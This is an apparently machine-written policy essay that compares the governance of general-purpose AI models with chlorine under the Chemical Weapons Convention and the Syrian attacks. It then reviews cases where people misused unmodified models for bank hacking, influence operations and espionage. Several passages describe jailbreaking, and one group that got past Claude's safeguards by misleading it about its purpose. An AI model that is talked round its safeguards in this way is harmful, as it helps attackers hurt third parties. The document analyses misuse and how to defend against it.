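# Governing general-purpose AI models when the harmful use needs no special modification

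## What does it mean for a harmful use to need no special modification?

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, are computer programs that can do many kinds of task for many kinds of user. Governments and the companies that make these models have to decide who may use them and for what. This decision is especially difficult when a model can do serious damage as its maker supplies it, without retraining or tampering. Chlorine has posed the same difficulty for more than a century, because waterworks disinfect drinking water with the same gas that attackers have used to kill people.

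### Terms

A general-purpose model can do a much wider range of tasks than other AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with narrow AI, which is built for one task or a few similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. This range comes from the way developers train the model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model learns by filling in words that its developers have masked in a huge body of text. The internal representation it builds in doing so is also useful for many tasks that nobody trained it for.

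Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine the model's output for a given input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Fine-tuning is further training, for instance on a large collection of X-ray images, that changes a finished model's behaviour or skills. Someone can fine-tune a model without knowing how its original developers built it, and without those developers knowing. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the companies behind most of the strongest models don't release theirs. Customers instead send requests to the company's computers and get answers back.

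A dual-use technology can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, though in export control the term often refers more narrowly to civilian and military uses. Brundage, Avin and colleagues argued in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that AI is dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is", because some tasks that require intelligence are benign and others are not. One of their examples, software that checks other software for security flaws, is useful to both attackers and defenders.

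*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. Unmodified misuse is misuse of a model as supplied, without fine-tuning or any other change to the model. Wording a request to get round the model's refusals (jailbreaking) still counts as unmodified, because the weights stay the same. So does adding software that lets the model run programs and try again when it fails.

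Removing a safeguard is a modification, though sometimes a tiny one. Anderljung and Hazell note that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. The boundary between modified and unmodified use is therefore blurry for models that people can download, but fairly clear for a model that stays on its supplier's computers.

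### Uranium, a drug-discovery model, and chlorine

Natural uranium cannot be used to make a nuclear bomb without enrichment, because only about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and weapon designers want around 90. Reaching that level takes many centrifuges, specialised parts and a lot of time, and inspectors can look for all of these. Enrichment plants also make ordinary reactor fuel, so a plant's existence does not prove that anyone is building a weapon, but inspectors can measure how far it has enriched its uranium and raise the alarm if the level exceeds what any reactor needs.

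In one AI example, the harmful use began with an alteration to the model. Ekins recounts in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals altered their own drug-discovery model, MegaSyn, for a 2021 conference on weapons risks. The altered version generated 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in under six hours. Nobody synthesised any of them, and according to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the researchers published the result as a warning.

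When a harmful use depends on altering a model, a legislator can forbid the alteration, and a supplier that keeps the weights private can refuse to make it. The alteration is therefore a specific step to target, though an inspector would find it much harder to detect than a centrifuge hall.

Chlorine offers no such step. The gas in a waterworks' cylinder is already as poisonous as the gas in a weapon.

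Some general-purpose models, like chlorine, can be used for harm without special modification. The AI company Anthropic announced one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that, when directed by a user, it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. On one set of flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced working exploits 181 times, while an earlier Anthropic model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Their usual prompt was a paragraph essentially asking it to find a security vulnerability in the program. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training gave the model a similar task overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

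These results come from a company testing its own product, but outside testers found much the same. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, saw Mythos Preview carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks in controlled tests, after testers told it to and gave it network access. The institute says the best models could barely finish beginner-level tasks of this sort two years earlier.

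No step in development pointed to the harmful use either, because Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to attack software. According to Carlini and colleagues, the ability emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model much better at patching flaws.

### Why the unmodified case is the hardest

A regulator can prevent nuclear bombs and still allow reactors by restricting high uranium enrichment. There is no equivalent restriction for attacks on software, because attackers do the same things with the model as the defenders who repair software.

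Defenders write exploits as well as find flaws, so the distinction between the two doesn't separate defensive use from harmful use. The research group Epoch AI treats them as separate abilities and points out that an attacker needs both. But when Carlini and colleagues searched for flaws, they had the model attach a proof-of-concept exploit to each bug report, which is a good way to show that a flaw is real. An attacker differs in using the exploit on someone else's machine without permission, and the request to the model need not reveal that.

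That leaves the blunt option of withholding the model, or the ability, from everyone. This stops the attackers and also the people who would have fixed the flaws. Anderljung and Hazell call the general problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and they give a way of reckoning it. Multiply two ratios:

- The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use.
- The Targetedness Ratio is the chance that a restriction catches a misuse, divided by the chance that it catches a legitimate use by mistake, times how hard it hits the misuses it catches relative to the uses it catches.

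If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than the value it destroys.

A hypothetical example shows why misuse that needs no special modification is so troublesome. Suppose 10,000 people ask a model to find flaws in a program. Ten of them mean to attack it, and each attack does a hundred times as much harm as each legitimate request does good. The Value Ratio is then 10 × 100 ÷ 9,990, or about 0.1. If the requests look identical, any filter blocks attackers and defenders at the same rate, so the Targetedness Ratio is 1 and the product of the two ratios is also about 0.1. The filter therefore destroys about ten times as much value as the harm it prevents, however strict it is.

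Suppose the supplier has information beyond the wording of the request and can block 90% of attackers while turning away only 2% of defenders. The Targetedness Ratio rises to 45 and the product to about 4.5, so the restriction is well worth having.

If each attack did ten thousand times as much harm as a legitimate request does good, the Value Ratio alone would be about 10, high enough to justify withholding the ability from everyone. Much of the disagreement over restricting models is therefore about how bad the worst misuse is. The rest is about whether anyone can obtain information that distinguishes malicious users from legitimate ones.

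### Three kinds of control, and four places to apply them

Governments already have three ways of handling dangerous goods with legitimate buyers, and each rests on a different piece of information.

A list-based control regulates items according to what they are. An authority names certain items or describes them technically, and the rule applies to whatever matches the list. It does not cover anything else, however dangerous.

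An end-use control applies to any item, whether or not it is on a control list, when someone intends it for a forbidden purpose or there is a risk that it will be used for one.

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which banks have long worked under, focus on who wants a product or service. They require the supplier to identify its customers, judge the risk they pose, monitor their activity and report what looks suspicious.

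Wang and colleagues doubt that regulators should target the model itself. The same model may draft a contract, write a children's story or debug code, and these uses share little beyond technical properties such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it, which are easy to measure but poor guides to harm. Wang and colleagues want regulators to focus on particular uses and on the whole chain of events that leads to an injury. Anderljung and Hazell partly agree. They expect measures late in the chain to be better targeted, because by then people know more about what the user is doing. But they defend restricting the capability itself where the harm is large, later measures are too weak, and the restriction can be narrow enough.

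A government can apply any control it picks to an AI model at four places: the weights, access to the model, its individual outputs, and the physical or digital steps that follow.

The weights matter most because anyone who has them can bypass nearly every other control. Rules can limit who receives the weights and whether the developer may publish them. Developers can also influence what a model learns. OpenAI, for example, filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2. Filtering training data looks unpromising for a coding model, because if finding flaws and fixing them improve together, a model made deliberately bad at one will probably be bad at the other.

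When a model stays on the supplier's computers, rules on access govern who may send it requests, and rules on outputs govern which answers come back. Anthropic's release of June 2026 used both. The public got Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block some requests. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model with safeguards lifted in some areas. Giving vetted users abilities that the public version withholds is known as managed access, though companies often call it trusted access. The newer version of the restricted model still goes to vetted organisations through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The safeguards on the public version also stop some legitimate requests, and Anthropic said at the June release that it was working to reduce these false positives.

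Harm also depends on what happens after the model has answered. A toxin design hurts nobody until someone gets the ingredients and makes the toxin, so Anderljung and Hazell suggest that companies selling chemical synthesis could screen their orders. In software, the corresponding step is attacking a live machine, which defenders can prevent by patching it first, though they don't always do so quickly. When Carlini and colleagues published their results, more than 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched.

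### Where the comparison with chlorine breaks down

Chlorine is a useful comparison for AI models because the ordinary product can be used as a weapon without modification. The comparison is poor in other ways, and the differences do not all have the same implications for governance.

Chlorine is used up, whether a waterworks adds it to the supply or an attacker empties a cylinder, so each further use requires more. It also has to travel by lorry or rail in heavy containers that guards can count and customs officers can stop. A model's weights are a file that anyone who has them can copy at almost no cost and send across a border electronically, and a copy does not run out with use. Brundage and colleagues argued in 2018 that an AI system that can do a task once can do it many times over, given more computing power or more copies. They also observed that other people were reproducing many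 new AI algorithms within days or weeks.

A chlorine merchant cannot monitor or stop a customer's use of the gas after delivery, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can do both. It can record requests, refuse individual ones, notice patterns over weeks and close accounts. The company has this advantage only as long as it keeps the weights to itself. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall weights it has released, that users can then remove the safeguards more easily, and that people can run the model where nobody is monitoring it.

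Withholding a model also sacrifices more than withholding a gas, because a model can help defend against the attacks it makes possible. Chlorine in a reservoir doesn't protect anyone from a chlorine attack, but when a defender uses an AI model to find and patch a flaw, no attacker can use that flaw once the patch is installed. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to come out ahead in the long run for this sort of reason, though they allow that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release models carelessly. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, were uncertain which side would gain more.

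## How does the law treat chlorine, and why is it still used as a weapon?

On 22 April 1915, German forces released around 160 tonnes of chlorine against Allied lines near the Belgian town of Ypres. *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, published by the European Union Institute for Security Studies, dates modern chemical warfare from that attack. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that opened for signature in 1993, now prohibits using chlorine this way. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, and its armed forces then dropped chlorine on Syrian towns for years. There was little doubt that this was illegal, but chlorine remained easy to get, and it is hard to see how any treaty could have changed that.

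### A definition based on purpose

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article II of the Convention broadly defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, regardless of where it came from or how it was produced. Chlorine meets this definition, as do many chemicals found in an ordinary factory.

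Every toxic chemical then counts as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". There are four such purposes:

- peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, research and medicine;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that do not rely on poisoning as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

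Even then, the types and quantities of the chemical have to be consistent with the purpose.

This rule is the general purpose criterion. It makes prohibition the default, as disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders explains in *What is a chemical weapon?*, a 2018 post on his blog The Trench. Whoever holds a chemical needs a permitted purpose, so nobody has to show that the chemical is on a list of weapons. A cylinder of chlorine can therefore become a chemical weapon when somebody decides to attack with it, even if its contents haven't changed.

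The condition on types and quantities is useful because inspectors can see stocks but not intentions. Suppose an army unit with no water to treat keeps a large store of chlorine and says it is for disinfection. The store doesn't fit the explanation, so the exception doesn't apply. In *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, the OPCW calls this the principle of consistency. It adds that each component of a chemical weapon counts as a weapon by itself, so a government can't escape the ban by storing the gas and the bombs in separate buildings.

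The test is much less useful when the holder really does treat water. A waterworks may legitimately hold enough chlorine for an attack, and its stock would look normal until some went missing.

### What the Schedules do

Inspectors cannot track every toxic chemical, so the Convention has an annex with three lists, called Schedules, of chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors then check. The OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019) gives the criteria for each list, and its *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* gives the trade rules. Controls are generally lighter for chemicals with more ordinary uses.

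| Schedule | Typical contents | Ordinary uses | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nerve agents such as sarin and VX; mustard gas | Little or none | Only between members of the Convention |
| 2 | Mostly ingredients for making weapons | Some, but not in large commercial quantities | Only between members |
| 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, some ingredients | Often large-scale | Also to non-members that certify the end use and promise not to pass the chemical on |

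The Schedules determine what gets inspected, but the annex states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

The difference mattered in March 2018, when somebody tried to kill the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that only the Soviet Union had produced in any quantity. The general purpose criterion already covered these agents. Zanders noted that month in *Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the family was on none of the Schedules. The Convention's members added some Novichoks to Schedule 1 only in June 2020, according to Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020).

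Zanders notes that Russia tends to stress the Schedules over the general purpose criterion, which shapes some of its positions, including on chlorine. If only chemicals listed in the Schedules counted as chemical weapons, the Salisbury poison would not have been one in 2018, and chlorine would not be one now. The wording of the annex makes that reading very hard to defend.

### Why chlorine is on none of them

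By the criteria alone, chlorine looks like a candidate for Schedule 3. Armies have used it as a weapon, and a chemical can be listed there even if it is produced commercially in large quantities. Phosgene, another First World War gas with wide industrial uses, is on that Schedule.

Zanders gives two reasons for leaving chlorine off the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. The first is that none of the negotiators in the late 1980s and early 1990s believed anyone would choose it as a weapon again, and they were wrong. The second, which has held up much better, is that too much chlorine is produced, in his view, for any system of inspection to be possible.

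He put world production, trade and consumption at more than 55 million tonnes a year. *Rethinking Chlorine* (Schwan, Kleoff and colleagues, 2025) puts production at about 100 million tonnes for 2023. At that rate, the industry takes less than a minute to make as much chlorine as the Germans released at Ypres.

Europe alone produced 7.3 million tonnes of chlorine in 2023. Factories turn most of it into other substances on site, which makes it hard to track precisely. Even if inspectors could account for 99.9 per cent of it, the remaining 7,300 tonnes would be about 45 times the amount released at Ypres.

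Making less chlorine isn't a realistic option either. Schwan and colleagues report that more than half of all industrial chemicals and polymers rely on chlorine chemistry, and that a tonne cost only about €200 in Europe in 2019. The process that makes chlorine also makes nearly all the world's caustic soda, so chlorine will be produced as long as makers of paper, aluminium and soap need caustic soda.

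Even the looser reporting rules for chemicals that are on no Schedule don't cover chlorine. They apply to certain organic (carbon-containing) compounds once a firm makes enough of them, and chlorine contains no carbon. In *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, repeats the Convention's definition of a chemical weapon almost word for word. But as of June 2026, the US regulations did not apply to activities with unlisted inorganic chemicals, so an American chlorine plant had nothing to declare under them about its chlorine.

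### Who is left to watch it

That leaves most of the work to national governments. Each member of the Convention must ensure that all toxic chemicals on its territory, listed or not, serve only permitted purposes. It must also make it a crime for people and companies to do what the Convention forbids states to do. The OPCW names chlorine as an unlisted chemical of security concern and suggests measures such as reporting requirements, codes of practice and export controls, but each government decides which of these it needs.

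This arrangement could work reasonably well against a thief or a terrorist group. It is hopeless when the attacker is the government.

The Convention has international procedures for that case, and they cover chlorine. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another member country at very short notice, whether or not the site is declared, and the country has no right to refuse. But Zanders wrote in March 2018, about four years into the chlorine attacks in Syria, that no member had ever requested such a challenge inspection. Discussing the Salisbury case, he also noted that a country requesting one would need extraordinarily precise information about where to look. A challenge inspection for chlorine would be harder still, because finding a store of it proves almost nothing. In Syria the OPCW instead investigated alleged use, a procedure that starts only after someone has reported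 an attack.

### Chlorine in Syria

In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed more than 1,000 people near Damascus. The United States was considering air strikes, and Syria avoided them by agreeing to give up its chemical weapons. It joined the Convention in October, and by August 2014 an international operation had destroyed Syria's entire declared stockpile.

The chlorine campaign began before Syria's declared stockpile had been removed. *The Syrian Regime's Approach to Chemical Warfare* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2020) describes attacks on opposition-held towns in northern Hama in spring 2014 as the model for the next four years. Removing the stockpile did not affect these attacks because Syria could still lawfully hold chlorine to purify water, and the gas was cheap and easy to buy in quantity.

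Some of Syria's other chemical weapons also survived, but because the government had hidden them. The OPCW reported in *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026) that interviews with former Syrian weapons experts supported its earlier conclusion that Syria had never declared its whole programme. OPCW teams had by then visited eight undeclared locations. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) describes a cache that inspectors found later, which included rockets of the type used in the 2013 sarin attack. Better inspections might have found those rockets ten years earlier, but they would have done little about the chlorine, which could be stored openly until someone loaded it onto a helicopter.

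Chlorine is much less lethal than nerve agents. Schneider and Lütkefend report that medical workers and first responders counted 188 deaths directly from chlorine and treated more than 5,000 injured people. Most attacks killed few people or none, so they attracted little notice in a very bloody war. Schneider and Lütkefend think the main effect was psychological. Chlorine is heavier than air and sinks into the basements where people shelter from shelling, so an attack could make civilians afraid of the only safe place they had.

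### Counting the attacks

The Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a think tank in Berlin, has compiled the most comprehensive count of chemical attacks in Syria. GPPi researchers Lütkefend and Schneider (2020) explain in *Methodology* how the team counted attacks at sites it could not visit.

They collected reports from public sources and partner organisations, and ranked the sources in four grades. UN and OPCW investigators ranked highest, followed by people close to the events, such as doctors and rescue workers, then news media and human rights groups, and finally social media posts. They gave each reported attack a confidence level from 0 to 3, based on the number and quality of its sources. A single report from a medical charity, for example, was enough for level 1. Level 3 required confirmation by UN or OPCW investigators, or agreement among several of the other sources. By May 2020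 the team had 519 reported attacks, 349 of them at level 1 or higher.

Investigating who carried out each of those attacks would have taken far too long, so the team grouped them into a handful of patterns, mainly by type of munition. It then looked for a few very well-documented attacks within each pattern. If the evidence showed who was behind these "hinge cases", the team attributed the other attacks in the pattern to the same side.

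*Nowhere to Hide*, a 2019 study based on the 336 attacks GPPi had confirmed by then, attributed around 98 per cent of them to the government of Bashar al-Assad and the rest to the Islamic State group. The government used improvised chlorine munitions in at least 89 per cent of all the attacks. About 90 per cent of the attacks came after the sarin attack of August 2013, so most happened when Syria was already a member of the Convention.

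The main finding is more certain than the exact percentages, because only enormous errors would change it. The evidence for a level 1 attack may be just one organisation's account, and the German Foreign Office partly funded the study. Attributing attacks by their pattern would also give wrong results if one side imitated the other's methods. Lütkefend and Schneider accept that some reports may be false, since chlorine isn't the only cause of breathing trouble. They also suspect that they missed many attacks in areas held by the Islamic State, where reporting was dangerous, and they think government forces carried those out too.

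### What the OPCW established, and how long it took

International investigators have confirmed a small part of this record case by case. A joint body of the UN and the OPCW was responsible for naming the perpetrators until November 2017, when a Russian veto in the Security Council ended its mandate. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted to give the organisation that task, and its Investigation and Identification Team started work a year later.

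The team cannot convict anyone or formally rule that a country has broken the Convention, because it is not a court. Its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", is lower than a criminal court's and requires enough reliable information to persuade a careful and impartial observer.

In its report on Douma, a city near Damascus, the OPCW (2023) found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter dropped two cylinders on residential buildings on 7 April 2018. Chlorine from one of them killed 43 people, all of whom the investigators could name. The team had 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples, but the Syrian government never let it visit the site. The report came out in January 2023, almost five years after the attack.

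The next chlorine case took longer to attribute, more than nine years. In January 2026 the OPCW (2026) attributed an attack on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016 to the Syrian air force. The chlorine injured 35 named people and killed nobody. After Assad fled the country in December 2024, the new authorities gave the investigation team full access, the first Syrian cooperation it had ever received. The team learned that the military's general command had delegated to field commanders the authority to use chlorine, but it could not establish who gave the order in this case.

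Both investigations took about two years, but most of the delay came before the team began them. For Kafr Zeita, a separate OPCW mission first had to establish that an attack had probably happened, and it did not report until January 2022. The attribution team started on the case in March 2024.

Kafr Zeita was the fourth chlorine attack that the team attributed to Syrian government forces, and the earlier joint body had attributed at least three more. GPPi's figures imply roughly 300 chlorine attacks, so international investigators have identified who was responsible for only 2–3% of them.

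### The dispute over Douma

Critics have disputed the Douma case most strongly. In February 2019, Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, wrote an engineering assessment that judged both cylinders more probably placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. The OPCW's official fact-finding report, published days later, did not mention his assessment. The blog post *OPCW chief speaks about Douma leaked document* (2019) recounts that a group of critics, the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, published a leaked copy of the assessment and claimed that France, Britain and the United States had hijacked the organisation. Henderson later suggested that there may have been no chemical attack, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings*.

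The OPCW first investigated the leak and found that two former officials had failed to protect confidential information (OPCW, 2020). That may well be true, but it is irrelevant to whether the engineering was right.

In the 2023 report, which dealt with the engineering, the OPCW's outside experts found that Henderson had assumed a minimum drop height without justifying it. He calculated that a cylinder falling from that height would have gone through one of the roofs. The real cylinder had not, so he concluded that somebody had put it there. The experts replied that his results show, at most, that the cylinder fell from lower down.

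At the other building, Henderson thought the cylinder could not have passed through the hole in the roof with its valve intact. The experts estimated that it could, after the damage it took on impact. The team also noted that placing the cylinders by hand would have required people to carry heavy, awkward objects up several flights of stairs in two buildings, during intense shelling, without anyone in a crowded city noticing.

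This reply is convincing on the physics. The critics' complaint about procedure is harder to dismiss, because the 2019 report could have mentioned that one of the OPCW's own inspectors disagreed and explained why the others thought he was wrong.

### A ban without control of the material

The Convention made the chlorine attacks in Syria plainly illegal, even though chlorine is not on its Schedules, and gave investigators a basis for identifying who was responsible. The government that denied the attacks has since fallen, but the OPCW is preserving the investigators' evidence for transfer to a UN mechanism that prepares cases for prosecution.

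The law did not keep chlorine away from the Syrian military. To stop the attacks, GPPi's *Nowhere to Hide* urged the United States and other countries to target the military units that would be responsible for any future attacks, rather than to restrict supply. The helicopter fleet was to be a primary target because it had played a critical role in dropping both conventional and chemical barrel bombs. The threat of punishment was not enough to stop the attacks either. The United States, Britain and France launched missile strikes on government sites after Douma, but the last reported chlorine attack came 13 months later, in May 2019.

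The ban may have prevented attacks elsewhere or limited Syria's use of chlorine, but the Syrian record can't establish either. It does show that a government can belong to the Convention, give up its declared stockpile under international supervision, and keep attacking people with a gas it can legally buy. Anyone who wants to use the Convention as a template for AI has to account for this, and so do exporters, as the diversion of a chlorine shipment to Sudan has since shown.

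As of July 2025, well after Assad had gone, Syria still had not adopted the national criminal law against chemical weapons that the Convention requires of every member, according to the OPCW.

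## What does misuse of an unmodified model look like, and can the provider recognise it?

Misuse of unmodified models already happens outside laboratory tests like those of Mythos Preview. In late September 2026, somebody began breaking into South Korean financial firms with the help of general-purpose AI models. These models were available to any customer, and reports on the investigation mention no fine-tuning or other tampering. Covert political campaigns have also used ChatGPT, and spies and criminals have used Anthropic's coding agent, in both cases without modification.

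The record since 2025 gives some idea of how much a company benefits from being able to monitor customers' use of a model it hosts.

### The attacks on South Korean banks

The main source on the bank attacks is CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), which the American security firm published on 7 October. Coker's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that the attacker mainly used ARTEX, a tool for penetration testers, who attack computer systems to find their weak points, normally because the owner has hired them. ARTEX connects to other companies' models and uses them against a target; it has no model of its own. According to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Chinese security engineer had published ARTEX earlier that year, with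 a notice against using it on live systems.

In this campaign ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, a Chinese model. The attacker also used another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, and the American model Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code passes a user's instructions to a model and lets the model write and run software. It normally uses Anthropic's Claude models, but users can connect it to others.

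CrowdStrike said that the attacker asked Claude where criminals sell stolen Korean data. Beyond that, it is unclear how much Claude contributed. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) points out that the findings reported in the press don't show which model answered in the remaining Claude Code sessions. Some of what looked like Claude may have been a competitor's model running inside Anthropic's software.

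None of the companies was well placed to notice the misuse. If Claude Code sends its requests to another company's model, Anthropic sees little of the work. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker reached DeepSeek through a reseller. If so, DeepSeek would probably have seen the reseller's account, with the attacker's requests mixed with those of other customers.

CrowdStrike learned that the attacker had used AI because the attacker was careless. It traced the attacks to one internet address and from there to a second server, where the attacker had left histories of Claude Code sessions in publicly accessible folders. In one session, the user had asked for a security researcher's CV and supplied an age, a university and a home town. If the attacker had been more careful, investigators would have had much less evidence of how AI contributed to the break-ins.

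*AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) reports that South Korean regulators confirmed hacking incidents at 16 financial companies, which exposed the personal information of roughly 100,000 people. It is still uncertain how many of the incidents this attacker carried out. *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (The Korea Times, 2026) adds that neither the attacker's identity nor the amount of stolen data is confirmed.

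Moon asked Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on hostile groups, what AI had enabled this relatively unskilled person to do. "All of it," Meyers answered, but he also blamed the firms for leaving systems unprotected. In several cases the attacker got in through supporting systems, such as a loan inquiry service for brokers, rather than the core banking platform.

Meyers's answer probably overstates what the models added. Some older automated hacking tools could already find familiar flaws in a neglected website, and no published account compares what this person did with the models to what the same person could have done with older tools. Meyers's claim that AI lets one person attack many organisations in a very short time is more convincing, because this campaign lasted only from late September to early October. CrowdStrike sells defences against such attacks, which is a reason for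 some caution about its summary, but not about the files it found.

The developer of ARTEX responded by ending public releases, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). This does not affect the copies people had already downloaded.

### Influence campaigns from ChatGPT accounts

OpenAI could see much more of the two campaigns it disclosed a day after CrowdStrike's report. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one apparently in Russia and the other in Iran. Their operators could not have altered the model, because it stayed on OpenAI's computers. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that both groups connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. OpenAI doesn't allow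 access from Russia, but its ban had failed to keep the Russian group out.

The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The centre's local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to produce some forged "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings, but mostly for office work. They mainly had it write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

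People routinely ask chatbots for progress reports. The operators' reports were incriminating because of the activities they described, and they gave OpenAI an inside account of the campaign that it could not have got from the propaganda alone. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators had wanted a shortcut and that it "helped get them caught".

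The reports were not reliable, however. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian, Iranian ChatGPT Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI had to look for independent evidence of what they had achieved. In one case the operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI put the operation in category 5 on a six-category scale of reach, its highest rating for any operation it had disrupted.

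ChatGPT was not necessarily responsible for that reach. In most cases OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to make campaign material, which they may have made by hand or with another company's model. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), had already warned that hostile groups may use different models at different stages of their work.

The Iranian accounts used ChatGPT more directly, to polish long articles about the war between the United States and Iran and to draft pitches to editors in the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under those names, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. The group also generated batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone read. Linvill thought AI had made a real difference to the articles, because a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write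 English that legitimate outlets would publish.

Freelance journalists ask for the same help with articles and pitches every day. The campaigns deceived readers by inventing the authors, which a request to improve a paragraph may not reveal. According to OpenAI, both campaigns closely resembled those from before AI, with some of the work made easier. That seems about right for the Russian campaign but may slightly understate how much AI helped the Iranian one.

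Models do sometimes refuse when a request reveals its purpose. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The same user also asked it to edit status reports on covert operations, and OpenAI again learned far more from these than from the openly hostile request.

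### What Anthropic has seen on its own models

In September 2025, a year before the bank attacks, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code for espionage. It described the campaign that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to The Hacker News (2025), the group tried to break into about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. The group got past the safeguards by misleading Claude about who was asking and why. It had no access to the model's weights, so it could not have changed them.

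Because this group was using Claude itself, Anthropic could see far more than it could have seen in Korea. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists stages of the operation that the group carried out with Claude Code, from surveying targets to analysing what it had taken. Anthropic banned the accounts and added ways of flagging similar attacks. Even with its greater visibility, some of the break-ins succeeded before Anthropic stopped the group.

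The security blog mbgsec (2025) objected that Anthropic had published no technical data that would let anyone else investigate. The complaint is fair, especially about the claim that AI had done most of the work, which outsiders can't check. The blog also asked why Chinese spies who wanted secrecy would use an American company's model when they had plenty of Chinese ones. That choice is surprising, but it is hardly evidence that the attack didn't happen. The attacker in Korea later relied mostly on Chinese models, and no American company is known to have noticed.

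Anthropic has since studied a larger set of cases, the 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. Its automated safeguards and investigators found these accounts. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3 per cent of them, or about 560, used AI to write malicious software. It also notes that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may go elsewhere to avoid its monitoring.

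The figures also cover only the users Anthropic caught. Somebody whose requests looked like routine security work would not be among the 832, and the number of bans cannot be used to estimate how many such people there were. If the share of banned accounts that wrote malicious software is high, that may partly be because such software is comparatively easy to recognise.

Anthropic concluded from these accounts that dangerous users now differ from less dangerous ones in how well they organise AI tools into a working operation, not in technical skill. This makes misuse harder to recognise, because a provider that treats clumsy, beginner-level questions as a sign of low risk will miss people like the attacker in Korea.

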